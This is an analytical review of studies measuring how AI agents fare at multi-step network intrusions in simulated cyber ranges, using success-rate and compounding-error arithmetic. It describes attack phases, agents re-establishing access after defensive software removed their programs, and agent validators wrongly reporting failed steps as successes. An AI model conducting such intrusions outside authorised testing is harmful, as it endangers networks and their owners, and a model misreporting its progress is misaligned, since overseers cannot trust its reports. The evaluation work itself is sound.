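Nobody has measured how often attempts succeed, fail harmlessly or end the run at every phase of one intrusion, but several studies of agents in cyber ranges give enough data to test parts of the models of how errors compound. Agents improved greatly over the period these studies cover. In 2025, a leading AI model that wrote its own commands rarely got through a simulated company network. In November 2026, a newer one succeeded in all 12 of its runs in a network built to resist attack.

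### Incalmo and the number of decisions

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. A complete attack takes between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. They first tried existing systems, in which a language model writes each command itself, on ten of the networks. The best of these, which used a prompt the researchers wrote with a security expert, completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks.

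Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of this system's tasks had nothing to do with a successful attack, such as trying to break into services that had no weakness. It carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. An irrelevant task usually only wastes time, but botching an attack on a machine that leads to others also keeps the system from discovering those other machines.

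When the system did take over a machine, it often repeated the original break-in to send each later command instead of setting up a dependable connection. This creates another way for errors to compound. If each machine passes on a command 90% of the time, a command sent through four machines arrives only 66% of the time. The agent's record also filled up with detail. In one run, 108 commands left a record of 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

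Incalmo, the researchers' system, has the model choose among five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs carry out the tasks, and other software tracks what the agent has found and which machines it controls.

Suppose an intrusion takes five such tasks of ten commands each. A model that gets each command right 98% of the time, with no retries, completes all 50 in 36% of runs. If programs handle the commands reliably, the model has to make just five decisions, and at 98% accuracy on each it succeeds in 90% of runs.

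Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important target in 37 of the 40 networks within five runs. The best existing system, using the same model, did so in three networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Incalmo's programs also came with a library of working attacks on known weaknesses, so the two systems differed in more than the number of decisions.

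In a better test, Singer and colleagues replaced the broad tasks with 19 smaller predefined actions. The model still didn't have to write the commands, but it had many more choices to make. None of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks. Compounding errors could explain this, but a drop to zero could also mean that this version made some essential part of the attack too difficult.

In another test, the researchers replaced Incalmo's programs with agents based on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. With all five replaced, the system failed in all three networks. With only one replaced, it could succeed in all three, depending on which one. Errors compounding across five moderately reliable agents might explain the failure, but a single weak agent would also be enough to cause it. The researchers describe four of the five agents as promising, omitting the one that searches for information.

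These models are now old, and the networks had no defenders. The definition of success was also generous. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks under that definition, but it captured every important target in only nine. Sometimes the model stopped after capturing one.

### Five runs in the same network

Incalmo had five runs in each of 40 networks. It succeeded in all five runs in 28 networks, in only some runs in nine, and in no runs in three. Its total was therefore between 149 and 176 successes in 200 runs, or 75% to 88%. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, all five runs would have succeeded in only about 9 to 21 networks, and all five would almost never have failed in the same network.

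All three networks without a success required the agent to scan once from outside and again from a machine inside, because the inner scan would reveal a weakness that the outer one couldn't. The model didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan's results depend on where it starts. More runs wouldn't have helped much, but a single instruction to scan again after moving might have.

### Three runs in AgentCyberRange

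Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems in the eight ranges of AgentCyberRange, with three runs in each. GPT-5.5 took over 31.7% of the target machines per run on average, and 43.9% in at least one of the three runs. If every target had had the same independent chance in each run, the second figure would have been 68%. The other five systems also fell short of this prediction:

| Model | Targets taken per run | At least once in three runs, predicted | At least once in three runs, observed |
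|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 68% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 39% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 34% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 32% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 16% | 12.2% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are less reliable, because the researchers excluded runs in which it refused to continue.

GPT-5.5's percentages match an average of 13 of 41 targets taken over per run, and 18 taken over at least once in three runs. That makes 39 successful takeovers across those 18 machines, a 72% success rate on them, while the other 23 were never taken. The three runs reached about as many different machines as one and a half independent runs would have.

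Some of the gap arises because the agent has to take the machines in order. Suppose each range is a line of five machines, and the agent takes each one it reaches 64% of the time. It then takes an average of 31.7% of the machines per run, but its chance of taking a given machine falls from 64% for the first to 11% for the last. Three independent runs would take 61% of the machines at least once, instead of the predicted 68%. The order of the machines might therefore explain about 7 of the 24 percentage points between the prediction and the result, even if every machine were equally hard to take.

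Most of the rest probably comes from shared causes, such as a network that is hard for the agent in every run. In some ranges, the best agents took nearly everything, while in others they got no further than the entry point. GPT-5.5's two figures would fit a simple mixture in which it has a 70% chance per run of taking each of 45% of the targets and can never take the others. Further runs would then add almost nothing. Other mixtures fit too, and in some of them a hundred runs would add more targets. Three runs in eight ranges are too few to determine which mixture is right.

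Repeated runs did help when the agent tried something different. In one range, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another run it wrote its own attack on the same service and took control of the machine.

### Missed passwords and decoys

Retrying doesn't help an agent that never looks in the right place. In one failed attack that Liu and colleagues examined, the agents took over the machine that ran a company's internal wiki. They then needed to recover login details from that machine and use the wiki to find a password for the company's code repository. The code there contained a weakness in another application, which led to the next machine. The agents didn't search the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the route.

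None of the six systems solved this part of the range, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, a system built for authorised attack testing. If an evaluator had given the agents the password at the start, the test would have skipped the step where they failed. A high success rate on that test would be weak evidence about complete runs.

Agents also spent many of their steps on machines with no weakness, which does no harm in a test until the budget runs out. In another version of the test, Liu and colleagues gave the agents a map of the network, but several gained little from it because they still had to work out how to use the machines they had taken. Telling the agents what the actual weaknesses were and where to find them helped more, raising GPT-5.5's average to 46.3% of the targets per run.

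Some of the ranges include defences. Honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract intruders, recorded repeated contacts from the agents. When defensive software removed a program an agent had planted, the agent could sometimes alter the program and regain access. A warning in a log affects a score only if somebody or something responds to it. In selected ranges, another AI agent plays a defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. These ranges could help evaluators measure terminal mistakes, but the overall success rates don't show how many runs failed because of the defender.

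Liu and colleagues tested attacks on public web applications separately. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the known weaknesses per run. Over three runs, it found at least one weakness in 12 of the 15 applications, although not every weakness would let an attacker into the network. Multiplying 16.1% by 31.7% doesn't give the chance of getting from the internet to an internal machine, because an attacker doesn't need to find every weakness in a website.

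The web tests show a pattern that resembles compounding. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the weaknesses two interactions into an application, but only 11% of those six interactions in. That drop would fit each additional interaction stopping the agent about a quarter of the time. Deeper weaknesses may also be harder to recognise, so the figures don't establish that rate.

### Repetition that looked like recovery

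*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a later study for the National Research Council of Canada, examined how agents respond when a step fails during attacks in a simulated Windows network. It used two scenarios, which an expert had divided into nine and ten subtasks. It also used three ways of planning, in which the agent followed the expert's subtasks, wrote its own list from a stated goal, or explored the network first and decided what to do from what it found.

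Five AI models then read the complete record of each selected run and judged what had held the agent back. The study has 29 complete panels of five judges. The table covers 23 of them, from the four agents that the researchers compared across all the settings:

| Scenario | Source of the plan | Most common diagnosis | Judgments that found no meaningful change of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | Sound plan, badly carried out | 5 of 20 |
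| 1 | Model, from the goal | Faulty planning | 15 of 20 |
| 1 | Model, after exploring | Mixed | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | Expert | Faulty planning | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | Model, from the goal | Sound plan, badly carried out | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | Model, after exploring | Faulty planning | 12 of 15 |

Lohrasbi and colleagues told the judges to count a retry as a change of approach only if the agent revised its assumption, gathered useful evidence, established something it had been missing or adopted a really different strategy. Switching tools or rewriting a command didn't count if the agent kept the assumption that had failed. In several runs, an agent kept assuming that one user's credentials would work for another user as it tried one tool after another.

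By this definition, 92 of the 115 judgments were that the agent had not meaningfully adapted. If an agent's assumption is false, three attempts based on it are no more likely to succeed than one, however different the commands look, so the formula for independent retries overestimates the agent's chance of success.

In one counterexample, Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own plan in the first scenario, gave up on one way of obtaining credentials, switched to another and completed the objective. The expert's plan didn't ensure such recovery. Runs that used it showed more adaptation than the other modes in the first scenario, but in the second they were judged every time to show none.

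The researchers also identified subtasks where an agent used an unusually large amount of tokens, time and tries. For each measure, they calculated how many standard deviations the agent was above the average for that subtask, ignored any measure that was below average and added up the rest. High scores were concentrated in subtasks that involved obtaining credentials or moving between machines. Because the score compares agents with one another, a subtask where they all use equally large amounts gets a score near zero. The score can therefore miss the shared difficulties that matter most for predicting complete runs.

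In the second scenario, no agent following the expert's plan reached the last three of the ten subtasks. An evaluator would need to start agents with the earlier subtasks already completed to learn how they perform on those three.

### Steps marked complete too early

In this system, the acting model also served as the validator, which decides after each try whether the agent should continue or retry. Some validators accepted a newly created file, a started process or a line of printed text as proof that a step had worked, so the agent moved on without the access it needed. Across all 29 panels, 124 of the 145 judgments attributed the agent's difficulties at least partly to the validator or other surrounding software.

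Mistaking failures for successes can cancel much of the benefit of retries. In the earlier example of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success per try and up to three tries, the agent completes all ten in 92% of runs if it always recognises a failure. If the validator accepts 30% of failures as successes and the agent never goes back, it completes all ten in only 47%. A false success then has the same effect as a terminal mistake, even though nothing in the network has changed to prevent another try.

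The 30% is invented, because the study didn't measure how often validators were wrong. For the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the validators' explanations in a separate set of runs from the first scenario. Explanations of successes scored 0.70 out of 1 for caution, compared with 0.92 for explanations of failures. This suggests that validators were too ready to announce success, although some of the carelessly explained verdicts may have been correct.

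Nobody compared the AI judges' diagnoses with labels from human experts. At least four of the five judges agreed in 12 of the 23 panels in the table. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

For each combination of model, scenario and planning mode, the researchers chose the run that had made the most progress. This suits a search for problems that persist in an agent's best work, but it means the results can't be used as success rates. If runs were independent, an agent that completes 20% of them would complete at least one of five about 67% of the time. Choosing the best runs probably also leaves out many early failures, so the problems the judges found most often may not be the ones that most often stop an agent. The network had no active defender, and agents faced no penalty for being noisy.

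### A constant failure rate in The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute's 32-step range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines across four subnetworks, and the institute estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. These results can be used to test whether an agent is equally likely to fail at each step.

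A constant success rate of 96.3% per step matches the model's number of complete runs but predicts an average of only 18 steps. The difference comes from the seven failed runs, which must have averaged about 18 steps, whereas the constant rate predicts about 12. The model may have become more likely to fail as the attack went on, or a few later steps may have been especially hard. With only seven failed runs, the difference could also be chance.

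### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute chose not to plant a route for the agents to find. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

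Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and gives the median time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

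A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so none of its runs would have finished within Liu and colleagues' two-hour limit. The institute also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The most important caveat to these results is that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The 12 successes therefore roughly measure how often the models succeed after first access. If an agent could gain that foothold from outside in only half its runs, its success rate for the whole intrusion would be at most 50%.

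The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for and responding to intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access, which may have made their work harder.

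The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than this range required. That is reasonable as a statement about skill, but 12 out of 12 isn't a minimum success rate for intrusions in general, because agents could succeed much less often against a defended network that they have to enter from outside.

### What twelve successes imply

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its Zero Energy runs, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, which gives a bound of 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

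If a run has 20 necessary steps, an overall success rate of 78% corresponds to 98.8% per step (0.988^20 ≈ 0.78). With 100 steps, it corresponds to 99.8% per step. These rates count a step as successful if the agent eventually completes it, so the agent could still make mistakes often. With three independent tries at each of the 20 steps, a 77% chance of success per try would be enough. With five tries, 58% would be enough, and a 15-hour run leaves time for many retries.

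The bound also implies, at the same confidence level, that terminal mistakes ended at most 22% of runs, or about 1.2% per step over 20 steps. This limit applies only when no people are responding, because an action that would have alerted a security team had no consequences for the model here.

All 12 runs took place in the same network, so the bound applies only to further runs in that network. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs in each of its 28 best networks but failed every run in three others, and testing it in just one of the 28 would not have revealed those failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy but averaged only 59% in Irregular's scenarios.

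Compounding could explain the jump from no successes by GPT-5.6 Sol to an unbroken series by GPT-6 Astra. Over 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% raises the complete-run rate from 4% to 82%. But a single step that only the newer models can do would produce the same jump. The institute saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before, so a new ability may well have mattered. The records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs could help decide between these explanations, since failures spread along the attack would point to compounding, while a missing ability would be more likely if they all came at the same obstacle.

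### Two starting points in one range

None of these studies reports success rates for both complete runs and runs started partway through the same range, and no other intrusion study appears to do so either. Lohrasbi and colleagues varied who made the plan, not how much of the attack was already complete. The hints in AgentCyberRange gave agents information but didn't start them further along the attack. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, but those challenges are separate tests from Irregular's longer scenarios.

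The next version of Zero Energy could provide part of the missing comparison. Thesis9 reports that the institute plans to start some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold. Suppose that in 100 runs from outside, the agent gains a foothold in 60 and finishes 50, and that it finishes 95% of the runs that start from a foothold. Multiplying 60% by 95% would predict that the agent finishes 57% of the runs from outside, compared with the 50% it finishes in this example.

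In this example, the agent finishes 83% of the runs in which it gained its own foothold (50 of 60), compared with 95% of the runs that started from the prepared one. The institute could calculate that difference only if it recorded how many of the outside runs gained a foothold. Without that count, it could divide 50% by 95% and conclude that the agent gets in 53% of the time, but this would assume that the two kinds of foothold are equally good.
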